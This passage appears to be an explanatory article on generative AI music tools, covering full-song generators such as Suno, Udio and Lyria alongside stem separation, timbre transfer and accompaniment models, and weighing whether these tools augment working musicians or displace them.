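# Generative AI music tools and working musicians: augmentation, replacement and playing with real instruments

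## What music AI tools take in, what they return, and what musicians are paid for

Generative AI music tools are programs that use neural networks trained on large collections of recordings to make new recorded music or alter existing recordings. The early ones were research curiosities. In 2020 the model Jukebox could produce whole songs with singing, but the sound was poor and a song took hours to compute. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) dates the change to early 2023, when Google's MusicLM began turning text descriptions into minutes of plausible music. Two American startups, Suno and Udio, soon offered complete songs with vocals to anyone with a web browser, and in 2024 the three major record companies sued both for copyright infringement.

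The phrase "AI music" covers two rather different kinds of tool, which is part of why people disagree about whether it helps musicians or replaces them. A full-song generator returns a finished song from a text prompt. A video editor who needs music under a clip might type "upbeat indie rock, 90 seconds" and get back a track with drums, bass, guitars and perhaps a singer. A performance-based tool works mainly from something a musician has played, sung or written. A guitarist might upload a recorded riff and ask for a bass line to go under it, or for the same notes on a cello. The riff already determines the key, tempo, groove and much of the melody, while the editor's prompt leaves almost all of these to the software.

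### What musicians are paid for

Few musicians live on one kind of work. Songwriting earns royalties, which publishers and collecting societies pay out when someone streams, broadcasts or publicly performs the song. A commissioned piece, such as a game score, usually also brings an upfront fee. An arranger, who decides which instruments play which notes, typically gets a flat fee. So does a session musician, who is hired to play on another artist's recording or show, though in many countries they also collect a small share of what broadcasters pay to use the recording. A producer runs the recording and shapes its sound for a fee and often a percentage of the record's income. Live performance pays by the show or through a share of ticket sales. Teaching pays by the hour and is the steadiest income for many players.

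Production music, also known as library or stock music, consists of ready-made tracks that composers and libraries license for video, advertising and broadcast. The customer buys a sync licence, which is permission to combine music with moving pictures. The composer may have sold the track to the library outright, or may keep a share of each licence fee and some royalties when a broadcaster airs the result. The video editor is a customer in this market, and the makers of full-song generators know it. When Google (2026) put its newest music model, Lyria 3.5, into the Gemini app in September, it suggested video backing tracks and brand jingles as uses.

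The guitarist's request involves different items on the list. Someone who wants a bass part under a riff can play it, program it or pay a session bassist, and may also want an arranger's or a producer's judgment. Neither request involves anything like a music lesson.

### How the models make sound

Digital audio is a list of tens of thousands of numbers per second, and a model that had to predict each one would be far too slow. Most systems therefore work on a compressed description of the sound. An audio codec has an encoder, which turns sound into this description, and a decoder, which turns the description back into sound. Modrzejewski and colleagues work through the arithmetic for MusicGen, an open model from 2023. Its audio has 32,000 samples per second. The codec splits these into blocks of 640, which gives 50 frames per second, and describes each frame with four tokens. Each token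 is an entry number in a table of 2,048 stored patterns. The first token identifies the closest pattern, and each later token describes the error left by the ones before it.

So one second of music becomes 200 tokens, or 2,200 bits. Uncompressed at 16 bits per sample, the same second would take 512,000.

A music language model treats these tokens as a text model treats words. In training, developers adjust the network until it gives high probability to the token that comes next in a recording. To generate music, the software draws a token at random according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats, so the same prompt yields a different piece each time. Thirty seconds of MusicGen output needs 6,000 tokens. The model produces them in 1,503 steps because it predicts four token streams side by side, each starting one frame later than the one before. A lower token rate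 allows a longer piece for the same computing, usually with some loss of sound quality.

Diffusion models use a sequence of real numbers, called a latent, as the compressed description instead of table entries. During training, developers add varying amounts of random noise to the latents of real recordings and train a network to predict the noise. To generate music, the software starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the predicted noise until a clean latent remains, which the decoder turns into sound. A tool can also start from a recording with only some noise added, for example to rework a guitar take. Each step updates the whole excerpt, so a longer piece needs more computation per step but not more steps. Modrzejewski and colleagues know of only one comparison between the two families of models that held training data and architecture fixed, and neither family came out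 ahead.

The two kinds of tool can run on either type of model. What separates them is mostly the conditioning, the information that steers the generation. A text prompt is global: an encoder turns it into numbers that the network consults at every step, and "upbeat indie rock" bears on second 3 exactly as it bears on second 80. To make the output follow the prompt more closely, many diffusion systems compute two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and push past the difference:

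guided prediction = without + *w* × (with − without)

A weight *w* above 1 makes the output follow the prompt more closely but reduces variety. Other conditioning changes over time. Developers can align a chord sequence, a beat, a melody or another instrument's part frame by frame with the music being generated, or give the model a passage of audio to continue. The guitarist's riff enters this way, and it carries information about every moment, such as a bend or a late note. Adding a new control like this often takes further training, which may be one reason text came first.

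### From a prompt to a finished song

Suno and Udio launched full-song generation without publishing technical reports, so an account of how these tools work internally has to rely on what their competitors have published. Google DeepMind's model card for *Lyria 3* (2026) lists latent diffusion as the method and describes training on audio with text captions at several levels of detail. Researchers who build open or better-documented song generators describe much more.

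A common design uses two models in sequence. The first, a planner, is a token language model that takes the user's prompt and lyrics written by the user or a language model. It writes a coarse outline of the whole song, which may be a melody, a score, or a stream of tokens that keep pitch, words and timing but leave out tone colour. The second, a renderer, is usually a diffusion model. It fills in the sound of the voice and instruments, and a decoder turns that into a stereo file. This split helps keep verses and choruses coherent over several minutes, because the planner handles a short sequence and leaves the computationally demanding detail to the renderer. Qwen-Music, a 2026 system whose developers trained it on more than five million hours of audio, writes the vocal melody first. In blind tests, experts rated it level with the strongest closed commercial systems.

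Splitting the work between a planner and a renderer can also hurt the sound, because the renderer is trained on clean plans taken from real songs but in use gets the planner's own attempts, mistakes included. Some teams now train renderers on deliberately imperfect plans. Others do without the planner. DiffRhythm, for example, generates a whole song at once, in seconds.

Many developers add a final stage of training on listeners' preferences. Modrzejewski and colleagues tabulate 25 song generators from 2025 and 2026, 11 of which have this stage. Ratings are sensible training data because listeners easily notice errors that are hard to define in a formula, such as a garbled lyric or a wobbling voice. This training can also make the outputs more alike, which hardly matters to a video editor but may matter a lot to a songwriter looking for something odd.

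People using these tools write a prompt, choose among the results, and edit or replace the parts that did not work. Google's *6 tips for prompting Lyria 3 in the Gemini app* suggests describing the instruments, the way one section flows into the next, the type of voice and the lyrics. If a user names no instruments, Lyria picks some that suit the genre. According to rgb.ir's *Udio, and the downloads that were switched off*, a third-party summary of Udio's help pages, each request returns two songs, and a user can ask again until the account's allowance runs out, which is three requests of the longest size a day on a free account and up to 2,400 or 6,000 credits on the paid plans. WBUR's *Mass.-based AI song generator startup Suno angered the music industry*, an Associated Press story from early 2026, describes Suno's chief executive and a research scientist making a track at headquarters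 without playing an instrument. They type "Afrobeat", "flute", "drums" and a tempo of 90 beats per minute, get a rhythm, and adjust it with editing tools. After listening, they judge that the flute is promising and the percussion needs work.

These are real decisions, and a producer makes many like them, but the video editor can skip them and use the first result.

### What Suno, Udio and Lyria accept now

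The two kinds of tool are now harder to tell apart because full-song generators also accept recordings. In September 2026 Suno released three models. Suno's *Introducing v6* (2026) presents v6 as the polished flagship, v6-wild as the less predictable model and v6-mini as the free one. The company lists text, audio, images and video as starting points. Users can ask in ordinary language for a gospel choir in the chorus without changing the rest of the song, or change a single word of the lyric. Suno developed the models with Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe, and still blocks prompts that ask for a known artist's likeness, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). Suno also plans to retire its earlier models, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). Once it does, tests of those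 models will describe software that nobody can use.

Suno has a second product, Suno Studio, for people who record music. It resembles a digital audio workstation, or DAW, the software in which musicians record, edit and mix. In a September 2025 press release, Suno promised that Studio would generate vocals, drums and synthesizers to fit audio that the user uploads. These come as stems, separate recordings of single parts of a song. According to BetaNews' *Suno Studio is an AI-powered audio workstation for artists and producers*, users can export the results as audio and as MIDI, a format that records which notes to play, when and how hard, but not the sound. A guitarist could therefore export a generated bass line as notes and play it on a real bass.

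Udio also accepts recordings. According to its help page, paying subscribers can upload their own audio and have the service extend it at either end, regenerate a selected stretch, remix it, or open it in an editor. But Udio switched off downloads in October 2025, when it made its licensing deal with Universal Music Group, and many users left in frustration. Because the results have to stay on the site, Udio is unsuitable for most recording work. The company is now planning a licensed app for fans with four creation modes, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio’s licensed AI music app will be called Starstruck*.

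Google's music tools differ in what they accept and return. For developers who call the model directly, Google's *Lyria 3.5* page lists text and images, but not audio, as inputs, and 44.1 kHz stereo audio and lyrics as outputs. Music Business Worldwide's *Google’s Flow Music adds song generation, editing and stem splitting to Spaces* reports that users of Flow Music, Google's music-making site, can make covers, replace sections, extend tracks and split recordings into stems. The Decoder's *Google's Lyria 3.5 music model now lets users edit individual track sections* reports that they can also expand a short melody into a full song, and that tracks run from 30 seconds to 3 minutes.

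Sorting tools by what they do with their input therefore makes more sense than sorting them by brand. The table uses a few more terms. Timbre transfer keeps the notes and timing of a recording but changes the instrument it seems to come from. Accompaniment generation produces a new part that sounds at the same time as the musician's, while continuation produces music that follows the musician's part. Stem separation splits a finished mix into estimated stems. Latency is the delay between a musician's action and the system's audible response.

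| Tool type | Input | Output | Decisions left to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-song generator, text only | Prompt, sometimes lyrics or an image | Finished song, often with vocals | What to ask for, which result to keep, which sections or words to change |
| Full-song generator with an upload | A recording plus a prompt | A cover, a remix or a longer song built around the recording | The original idea, how much of it must survive, then everything in the row above |
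| Timbre transfer | A recording of one instrument or voice | The same performance with a different sound | Every note, the timing and phrasing, the target sound |
| Accompaniment generation | One or more existing parts | A new stem that fits them | The original part, the style of the new one, whether to keep it, replay it or hire someone |
| Continuation | A passage of audio or notes | The music that follows | The opening, where to cut, what to do with the rest |
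| Live partner | Playing, as it happens | An immediate musical response | What to play next, when to leave room, when to stop; latency limits all of these |
| MIDI generator | Notes, chords or text | Notes without sound | Editing, choice of instrument, the performance itself |
| Stem separation | A finished mix | Estimated stems | Which parts to keep, mute, replace or learn from |

### Whether a musician can train it, fit it in and steer it

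In *MusGU+*, Ibáñez-Martínez, Serra and colleagues (2026), researchers in Barcelona who also make music, tried to measure how useful these tools are to working musicians, which a table of inputs does not show. They scored ten systems on 15 criteria under three headings. Adaptability covers whether musicians can train a system on their own material, with the computer and recordings they are likely to have. Usability covers access, speed, licensing and whether the system works inside the software musicians already use. Controllability covers what a musician can feed in, and how precisely those inputs control the result over time. A system scores 1, 0.5 or 0 on each criterion, for full, partial or no credit.

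Four performance-based systems, DDSP-VST, Neutone Morpho, RAVE and AFTER, scored highest on usability and controllability. All four can change the character of incoming sound in real time and run inside common music software. Musicians can also train DDSP-VST, Morpho and RAVE on small collections of their own audio (full credit required that minutes to a few hours be enough). Training Morpho involves dragging recordings into a window and doesn't require a graphics card, but the trained model stays tied to the company's platform. AFTER is harder to retrain. Suno and Udio scored lowest on controllability because the team found that users could steer only the output as a whole, not individual musical features. It also found no practical way to train either one on a musician's own work. Their websites are easy to use, but the researchers argue that this is a poor guide to whether a tool supports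 musical practice.

The scores need to be read with some care because the team, as it acknowledges, worked from papers, documentation and interfaces, did not judge the sound, and ran no study with musicians. It also drew up the criteria partly with RAVE in mind, citing RAVE's small training sets and live use as reasons to measure those things, so RAVE's good scores partly reflect the choice of criteria. The threshold for real-time use is generous, since it gives full credit for delays from milliseconds up to a few seconds, and nobody can play in time with a system at the slow end of that range. The assessment does not cover MIDI tools.

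Suno has also added features since the team looked at its product pages in February 2026. Contrary Research, which writes reports for investors, describes a Custom Models feature that lets users train up to three personalised versions of Suno's model, and another that captures the user's own voice for generated songs. Together with section editing and MIDI export, these would probably earn Suno partial credit on points where it had none. I don't expect them to close the gap, because a request to change the chorus works on a section at a time, whereas DDSP-VST follows the pitch and loudness of a player's line from moment to moment.

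### Augmentation and displacement at three levels

A single purchase of an AI tool can augment one musician's work and displace another's, so its effect depends on whose work one counts. Augmentation means that the tool raises what a musician can make or earn while the musician still does the work. Displacement means that work or income that would have gone to a musician goes to a machine, or to someone using one.

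The user-level comparison is between the same person with and without the tool. A guitarist who gets a bass line in a minute and finishes more songs has gained. A video editor who uses the tool has also gained, but the editor is not a musician, so that gain should be counted separately from musicians' gains.

The effect on musicians the user would have hired depends on what would have happened without the tool. Suppose a guitarist used to record four songs a year and paid a bassist for each, but finishes ten with an accompaniment tool. If the guitarist now hires a bassist for half the songs, the bassist gets five sessions instead of four. If only the two best songs get a real bass, the bassist loses half the work. The break-even share is 4 in 10. A guitarist who never hired anyone, and used to program the bass or leave the song unfinished, displaces nobody. Similarly, a generated track replaces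 a composer's fee if the video editor would otherwise have bought a library track, but not if the clip would have gone out silent.

AI music tools can also affect musicians who have no contact with the people using them. Music libraries may cut their prices to compete with a cheap AI subscription, and composers who don't use AI would then earn less per track. Generated songs can also compete for the same listeners and royalties on streaming services. But cheaper music might also create work for musicians if it leads people to make more videos, demos and records, some of which need players. Musicians' total income could rise even if session bassists, as a group, earn less.

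People who disagree about these tools are often making claims about different things. In an Associated Press story carried by WBUR, Jonathan Wyner, who teaches music production at Berklee College of Music, speaks of new kinds of music-making for "the creative musician". The singer-songwriter Tift Merritt says that AI companies have consumed musicians' intellectual property "in order to replace us". Both could be right, since Wyner is talking about the people who use the tools and Merritt is talking about the market.

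One case in the same story shows effects at all three levels. Christopher Townsend, a rapper in Mississippi, writes lyrics with ChatGPT, generates the songs with Suno and releases them as Solomon Ray, a fictional gospel singer. Townsend has clearly gained as a user. The music has topped Billboard charts, and Townsend points out that Solomon Ray never falls ill. Whether any gospel singer lost a job depends on whether Townsend would otherwise have hired one. The effect on the market is clearer, because Solomon Ray kept other acts out of the top place on those charts.

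## Transforming a recording of a real instrument

Some of the tools in the table above change an existing recording. Suppose a tenor saxophonist played a good four-bar phrase at a gig, with a slightly late entry, a growl on the top note and an audible breath before the last one, and only a stereo recording of the whole band survives. The saxophonist may want to isolate the phrase, or hear it on another instrument or in a different piece of music. These are separate operations, and each loses something different.

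### Stem separation

Most research systems split a stereo mix into four stems: vocals, bass, drums and "other", which holds everything else. Many different combinations of stems would add up to the same mix, so the network can only estimate a likely one from what it learned in training about how instruments sound.

Most current systems work on a spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. Each cell records how strong the mix is at that time and frequency, and where the wave is in its cycle (its phase). For each stem, the network produces a mask, a grid of the same size. The program multiplies the two grids cell by cell and converts the result back into sound. A mask value near 0 removes the cell from the stem, and a value near 1 leaves it unchanged. Values above 1 are useful when two instruments on the same pitch partly cancel each other in the mix, because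 the software then has to make the saxophone louder than the mix was. The mask can also shift the phase.

Training requires songs with real stems, and these are scarce. The standard public collection, MUSDB18-HQ, has 150 songs, 50 of them reserved for testing. Developers create more training examples from the other 100 by combining stems from different songs, such as the vocal from one and the drums from another. According to *The Costs of Reproducibility in Music Separation Research* (2026), training on these cacophonous mixtures improves separation.

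The usual score is the signal-to-distortion ratio, or SDR, in decibels:

SDR = 10 log10(signal energy / error energy)

The signal is the true stem, and the error is the difference between the estimated stem and the true one. If the error has one tenth of the signal's energy, the SDR is 10 dB, and if it has one hundredth, the SDR is 20 dB. A program that returned silence would score 0 dB, because the error would have as much energy as the stem.

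*SubRoformer* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares recent systems on the 50 test songs. The best average it lists is 11.99 dB, for BS-RoFormer, which its developers trained with 450 extra songs. That means an error of about 6% of the stem's energy. The team also ran the stem splitter in ACE Studio, a commercial program.

| System | Vocals | Bass | Drums | Other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
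| SubRoFormer, public songs only | 12.63 | 10.20 | 10.40 | 9.27 | 10.63 |
| SubRoFormer, 500 extra songs | 12.69 | 11.50 | 12.23 | 9.94 | 11.59 |
| BS-RoFormer, 450 extra songs | 12.72 | 13.32 | 12.91 | 9.01 | 11.99 |
| ACE Studio splitter | 11.67 | 11.83 | 10.93 | 9.26 | 10.92 |

Small gaps in this table mean little because the ACE Studio files were lossy exports and the scores depend on how SDR is computed. *Real-Time Music Source Separation on a Low-Power Audio DSP* (2026) reports that two common methods differ by up to about 1.3 dB per stem on the same songs. It also reports an SDR of about 4.5 dB for separation that runs fast enough for live use on a small audio chip, which means the error has more than a third as much energy as the stem.

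The saxophonist has a more basic problem, because the phrase ends up with the piano and guitar in "other", the category where all four systems perform worst. Separating it from those instruments requires a model trained on isolated saxophone.

An SDR score also doesn't show what kind of error remains. The error can be bleed, which is sound from another instrument left in the stem, or artifacts, which are sounds that were in none of the parts, such as a watery warble. *Beyond SDR* (Ding, 2026), a study from the Autonomous University of Barcelona, compared the drum stems that four open separators produced from the same 50 songs. BS-RoFormer and SCNet-XL had SDR scores within 0.05 dB of each other, but BS-RoFormer left less bleed, added more artifacts and distorted the steepness of the drum attacks about twice as much. HT-Demucs scored 10.1 dB, compared with 5.7 dB for Spleeter, a 2019 program,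 but it altered the variations in the drummer's loudness more than Spleeter did.

Ding concludes that separation preserves the timing of notes but not their attacks. The claim about attacks seems well supported. The claim about timing depends on a generous test, which counted a note as correctly placed if it fell within 50 milliseconds of the original. At 120 beats per minute that is two fifths of a sixteenth note, enough to cover much of the difference between a drummer who plays ahead of the beat and one who plays behind it. Ding also points out that listeners judge a note's timing partly by its attack, so a smeared attack can make a correctly placed note sound late. The study measured signals and did not test listeners.

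These faults matter less if the musician only wants to rebalance a mix, because the original drums hide a trace of cymbal in the vocal stem. Such traces are much easier to hear when a stem is played alone or over a new arrangement, which is how the saxophonist would want to use the phrase. Even with these faults, the extracted phrase is still the saxophonist's performance, with some damage and some of the other musicians' playing mixed in.

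### Timbre transfer

The saxophonist might now play the phrase again, alone, into a microphone, to hear it on a violin. Differentiable digital signal processing (DDSP), which Jesse Engel and colleagues published in 2020, brought this idea to a wide public. According to *Real-time Timbre Transfer and Sound Synthesis using DDSP* (2021), they also released an online demonstration where anyone could upload a melody and get it back as a trumpet or a violin.

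*Latent Space Explorations of Singing Voice Synthesis using DDSP* (2021) sets out the steps. The software cuts the recording into short frames and measures two things in each, the fundamental frequency, which is the pitch of the note, and the loudness. A network turns these two curves into settings for a synthesizer, which adds up sine waves and some filtered noise. For a steady note:

sound = *A* × [*c*₁ sin(2π*ft*) + *c*₂ sin(2π·2*ft*) + *c*₃ sin(2π·3*ft*) + …] + filtered noise

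Here *f* is the fundamental frequency, *A* is the overall level and each *c* is the share of one harmonic. If the saxophone plays a note at 220 Hz, the harmonics lie at 220, 440, 660 Hz and so on. Instruments differ in how they divide energy among these harmonics. A clarinet playing the same low note, for example, produces very little energy at 440 Hz.

Developers train the network on recordings of a solo violin until the synthesizer can rebuild them from pitch and loudness alone. The violin's tone is then stored in the network's weights. When the network receives the saxophone's pitch and loudness instead, it outputs the harmonics a violin would have at those values.

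The pitch and loudness curves preserve the late entry, the bends, the vibrato and the swell on a long note. They mostly lose the growl, and they capture the breath, the tongue on the reed and the key noise only as small bumps in loudness. Engineers could add more curves, but *A Review of Differentiable Digital Signal Processing for Music & Speech Synthesis* (2023) raises the deeper objection that the method treats timbre as whatever remains once pitch and loudness are removed. On a real instrument, timbre changes with pitch, effort, articulation and technique. A saxophonist who plays harder chooses a brighter, rougher sound as well as a louder one. To produce the violin version, the method has to infer what a violinist would have done.

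DDSP is also designed for one note at a time. A chord has several fundamentals, but the software detects only one, so a pianist or a strumming guitarist gets a line that jumps between notes.

RAVE, which came out of the Paris research centre IRCAM in 2021, does not measure pitch. It is an autoencoder, which pairs an encoder with a decoder as an audio codec does. If developers train it only on violin, the decoder can produce little except violin. A saxophone recording put through this model keeps its rhythm and rough contour but comes out sounding like a violin. The training material does not need to include the kind of sound being converted. In *Drum-to-Vocal Percussion Sound Conversion and Its Evaluation Methodology* (2025), researchers trained RAVE on vocal percussion alone and then used it to convert drums. Modrzejewski and colleagues cite the original report that RAVE generates 48 kHz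 sound at twenty times real-time speed on a laptop processor.

RAVE gives up accuracy for this. Its design doesn't force the output to match the notes in the recording, and the encoder's numbers have no fixed musical meaning. *AI in Music and Sound* (2025), an account of university seminars, quotes a student, Liam Fogarty, who tried to turn a violin into a vintage synthesizer and was surprised by the low fidelity. Fogarty stopped trying to imitate the synthesizer and composed an étude from the odd sounds that small changes in the playing produced. Many musicians who like RAVE seem to use it in a similar way, as an instrument with its own character.

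A later extension of DDSP adds separate, editable layers for notes, expression and sound between the player and the synthesizer. Researchers have also built a small RAVE-like model into a hardware synthesizer, with a knob that controls one quality of the sound. Newer systems try to avoid training for each instrument. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe a 2024 model that takes the moment-by-moment structure from one recording and the overall timbre from another, so a short violin recording can set the target sound. *LiveSynth* (2026) presents a streaming synthesizer that clones an instrument without retraining or builds one from a text description, and leaves rhythm and tests with human listeners to future work.

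*Diffusion Timbre Transfer Via Mutual Information Guided Inpainting* (2026) identifies which parts of a pretrained diffusion model's compressed description of audio carry mostly timbre. The software replaces those parts with noise, holds the others close to the original recording for part of the process, and then lets the model finish without that constraint. The settings still need brief tuning for each example, because a stronger new timbre always means losing some of the original structure.

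### Adding noise and removing it under a new description

The same trade-off governs a simpler and more common way to rework a recording. Instead of pure noise, the diffusion model starts from a mixture of the recording and noise:

*x_t* = *a_t* *x*₀ + *s_t* *e*

In this formula *x*₀ is the recording, usually in compressed form, *e* is random noise, and *a_t* and *s_t* set how much of each goes in. In one common version the squares of *a_t* and *s_t* add up to 1, so the noise supplies 19% of the energy when *a_t* = 0.9 and 75% when *a_t* = 0.5. The model removes the noise step by step while following a new text prompt, such as "solo cello", and fills in whatever the noise has hidden with sounds that usually go with the prompt.

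Quiet, brief details tend to vanish first, so the breath and the growl go well before the tune does.

In *Audio-to-Audio via Diffusion Warm Initialization*, Andrade and Schlecht (2026) tested how well a melody survives a change of instrument. They used an open model, Stable Audio Open, to turn an oboe melody into piano, with 100 denoising steps and the prompt "Grand Piano, Chords and Melodies". They varied the share of steps they skipped, since skipping more keeps the output closer to the recording. When they skipped less than about 65%, the output lost the melody. When they skipped nearly all the steps, it kept the melody but sounded less like a piano. The best compromise by ear was about 80%, both in this test and in a second one that turned strings into clarinet. They warn that the figure will differ for other models.

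Their measure of melody is fairly loose. It is 1 minus the fraction of all the pitches in the input and output that appear in both. If each has seven pitches and they share four, the distance is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6, which is also the limit that Andrade and Schlecht suggest as a rule of thumb. Some of that mismatch may come from the pitch tracker. By their definition, the measure ignores the order and timing of the notes, so it cannot show whether the output keeps the player's rhythm.

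They also found that the noise was often unnecessary. They could give the model the plain oboe recording in place of a half-finished piano piece, and it removed the oboe's character as if it were noise. Adding noise made the output more likely to contain notes that the oboist never played, and did not make it sound more like a piano.

For the saxophone phrase and the prompt "solo cello", the likely results are these:

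| | Low noise | Middle noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melody | Intact | Mostly there, perhaps with a changed or extra note | A different tune, perhaps of similar density |
| Timing | Intact, including the late entry | Note order and rough rhythm remain, while small delays may shift | New |
| Articulation | Growl and breath still audible, a little blurred | Bow strokes replace tonguing, and the growl is gone | New |
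| Player's identity | Recognisable, but it still sounds like a saxophone | At most the shape of the phrase, such as where it swells | Gone |

The melody row is based on the oboe experiment. The other rows are inferences from the way noise hides detail, and a particular model could behave differently.

Studies of other audio give some support. *Towards Automatic Evaluation and High-Quality Pseudo-Parallel Dataset Construction for Audio Editing* (2025), which covers general sounds, tested a model that replaced one sound with another at three noise levels. As the noise increased, the score for matching the new description rose from 3.0 to 3.5 out of 5, while the score for preserving the rest of the recording fell from 3.7 to 2.7. *FoleyForge* (2026) reports the same pattern for sound effects. *DirectAudioEdit* (2026) reports that music edits made by adding noise and then removing it sometimes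 match the text better than rival methods but lose more of the source.

Commercial tools offer this as a slider, called "input audio strength" in Stable Audio, a generator from the company behind Stable Audio Open. Stable Audio's *Prompting with audio* recommends 65% to turn a piano stem into a vibraphone, 40% to turn it into post-rock with guitars and strings, and 35% for a lo-fi hip-hop beat. Changing one struck instrument into another keeps most of the playing, whereas the hip-hop version needs the model to write drums and bass that aren't in the piano part. The guide doesn't explain how these percentages convert to noise levels, so they can't be compared directly with the 80% above. It also invites users to sing or hum an idea, but notes that the vocal function is an early version. Andrade and Schlecht got poorer results from humming than from instruments.

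### Uploads and covers in full-song generators

Full-song generators make the largest changes of this kind. Suno announced in June 2024 that paying users could build a song from any sound they uploaded (Shulman, 2024, *Audio Inputs*), and it added its Covers function that September (Suno release notes, 2024). Covers turns a recording into a new version in a style the user types. According to Saadeddine's *Introducing Covers*, it preserves the melody and accepts anything from a voice memo to a finished production. Users can also add sung lyrics to an instrumental. Free accounts can upload 60 seconds of audio and paid accounts up to eight minutes, according to Suno's *How to Use: Audio Uploads*. An Audio Influence slider adjusts the effect of the upload, but Suno's *How to Use: Creative Sliders* mentions it without further explanation.

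These functions may not use added noise at all. In *How AI Music Works*, Stewart (2026) infers, without inside knowledge of Suno, that it combines a model that predicts audio tokens with a diffusion stage for sound quality. If that is right, the software could be extracting something like a melody from the upload and composing a new recording around it. For the player, the result would resemble the right-hand column of the table, but with the melody kept.

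Suno's *How to Use Stem Cover in Studio* describes a narrower version that works on one part at a time and keeps its melody and rhythm. A user can hum a line and get a violin part, or tap on a table and get a drum groove. In Suno's example, taps recorded with a laptop microphone become a 1970s soul drum fill that follows the original timing fairly well. The user supplied the rhythm, and the software supplied the drum sounds, the choice of drum for each hit and most of the feel.

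These tools can change a recording too much or too little. Saadeddine warned in 2024 that a cover sometimes came back as the original clip with no change of style. Users have also had to correct timing by hand. Suno's *Improvements to Studio* (2026) reports better detection of the first beat in generated clips, which leaves users less aligning to do, particularly with unaccompanied vocals. The 2024 description of Covers applies to models that Suno is now retiring, and the current ones can probably preserve more of a recording. According to Suno, v6 lets a user ask in one request to take a riff from a song, isolate the guitar and build a beat around it. If the new track uses the isolated guitar as recorded, it keeps the guitarist's own playing, which a cover does not.

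The melody is the part of the recording that survives longest. By the middle noise level it is still easy to follow, but most of the performance, meaning what the saxophonist did with the melody, is gone. A listener who recognises the melody may assume that the performance is still there too, but the melody would be the same if another saxophonist had played it. Suno promises to keep the melody in a cover and mentions nothing else about the playing.

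A player can test a tool by recording the same phrase twice, once on the beat with a plain tone and once behind the beat with a growl. The player runs both takes through the same settings several times, and a friend tries to match each result to its take. If the friend does no better than chance, the tool has not kept an audible difference between the takes. Going by Suno's descriptions, a Stem Cover should keep the delayed timing but lose the growl, and a full Cover may not keep either.

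## Generating an accompaniment or a continuation for a musician's part

Some tools leave a musician's recording unchanged and generate new music to go with it. If a guitarist records a 12-bar blues, an accompaniment tool would add a part such as bass or drums under those 12 bars, and a continuation tool would generate bar 13 onwards. Infilling is closely related to continuation. The guitarist keeps the opening and the ending, deletes the middle, and asks for new music to join them.

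In each case the software draws new music at random from a probability distribution. If *x* is the guitar part and *y* is a new part, with bar numbers in brackets:

- accompaniment draws *y*(1–12) from *p*( *y*(1–12) | *x*(1–12) )
- continuation draws *x*(13–24) from *p*( *x*(13–24) | *x*(1–12) )
- infilling draws *x*(5–8) from *p*( *x*(5–8) | *x*(1–4), *x*(9–12) )

If a guitarist records 12 bars, an accompaniment model receives all of them before it writes a note. It can therefore prepare for a chord change in bar 5, and a bass note that clashes with the guitar there is a mistake. But many different phrases could follow bar 12, and the recording doesn't show which one the guitarist would want. Researchers can therefore check an accompaniment against the recording, but to judge a continuation they mostly have to ask the guitarist.

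### Learning to accompany by hiding a part

Developers usually train an accompaniment model on songs with separate stems. They hide one stem, mix some of the others, and train the model to predict the hidden stem from the mix. Few songs with real stems are available, so for *SingSong*, the first large system, Donahue, Caillon and colleagues (2023) at Google ran a stem separator over a million songs, about 46,000 hours of music. They then trained a model to generate the band from the voice. Microsoft's earlier Songsmith worked out chords for a sung melody and then retrieved a matching backing written by a person.

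The separated vocals still contained faint traces of the band, and the model learned to rebuild the band from those traces. It returned something close to the original backing when given a separated vocal, but mostly silence when given a clean one, which is what a real user would supply. The team largely fixed this by covering the traces with quiet white noise and giving the model only a coarse description of the singing. The coarse description probably weakened the harmony, because the drums came out stronger and more coherent than the chords.

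Listeners compared pairs of ten-second clips and chose the backing that suited the voice better. They preferred SingSong's backing 66% of the time over a human-made backing matched by key and tempo, and 34% of the time over the song's real backing.

*StemGen* (Parker, Spijkervet and colleagues, 2023) trains a model on real stems to generate a part for any instrument to accompany any combination of others. For each training example, the software mixes a random selection of a song's stems into a context and picks one of the remaining stems as the target. A song with *N* stems gives *N* × (2^(*N*−1) − 1) different pairs, so a five-stem recording gives 5 × 15 = 75. A small collection therefore provides many training examples. Training on sparse contexts as well as nearly finished mixes should also help a guitarist who has only a guitar part.

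Ten musically trained listeners rated the mixes from 1 to 5. Mixes with a real part averaged 3.64 and mixes with a generated part 3.46. Without the team's improvements to the sampling, the same model scored 2.89. The improvements matter because the most probable bass line is usually a common one. When the software kept the tokens the model rated most probable, the parts came out "monotonous and uninteresting", and when it chose more randomly, the attacks blurred and the loudness fluctuated. As a compromise, the team filled in earlier moments first and applied guidance, which exaggerates the difference between two predictions, to the context mix as well as the choice of instrument.

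In *Diff-A-Riff*, Nistal, Pasini and colleagues (2024) at Sony's laboratory in Paris trained a diffusion model on 12,000 multitrack recordings, cut into windows of about ten seconds. Along with the music to be accompanied, the user can supply a text description or a reference recording whose sound the new part should resemble. The team asked 35 listeners to rate how well various parts fitted a piece of music, from 0 to 100.

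| Part added to the music | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The real part | 70.1 |
| Generated from the music and an audio reference | 62.4 |
| Generated from the music alone | 42.3 |
| Generated from the music and a text prompt | 37.6 |
| A real part from an unrelated song | 12.3 |

The 42.3 score is closest to the case of a guitarist who uploads a riff and only asks for bass. The 62.4 may overstate the system's performance, because the audio references came from real test recordings, possibly from the very part that the model had to replace. The text score may be unfairly low, because the model was trained without text and the team paired prompts with music at random, so a blues recording could get a request for an electronic drum machine. *Improving Musical Accompaniment Co-creation via Diffusion Transformers* (Nistal, Pasini and Lattner, 2024) describes the laboratory's next version, which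 adds true stereo, better text control and faster generation.

### Current systems and commercial stem tools

Later systems organise stems differently. *MusicGen-Stem* (2025) presents a model that generates named parts one after another and can replace a part in an existing mix. Other developers treat all the stems of a song as parallel channels of one model, so separating a mix and adding a part become the same kind of calculation. According to Modrzejewski and colleagues, the parallel-channel systems they tabulate used public research data, while developers of the other kinds used licensed or in-house catalogues that outsiders cannot use.

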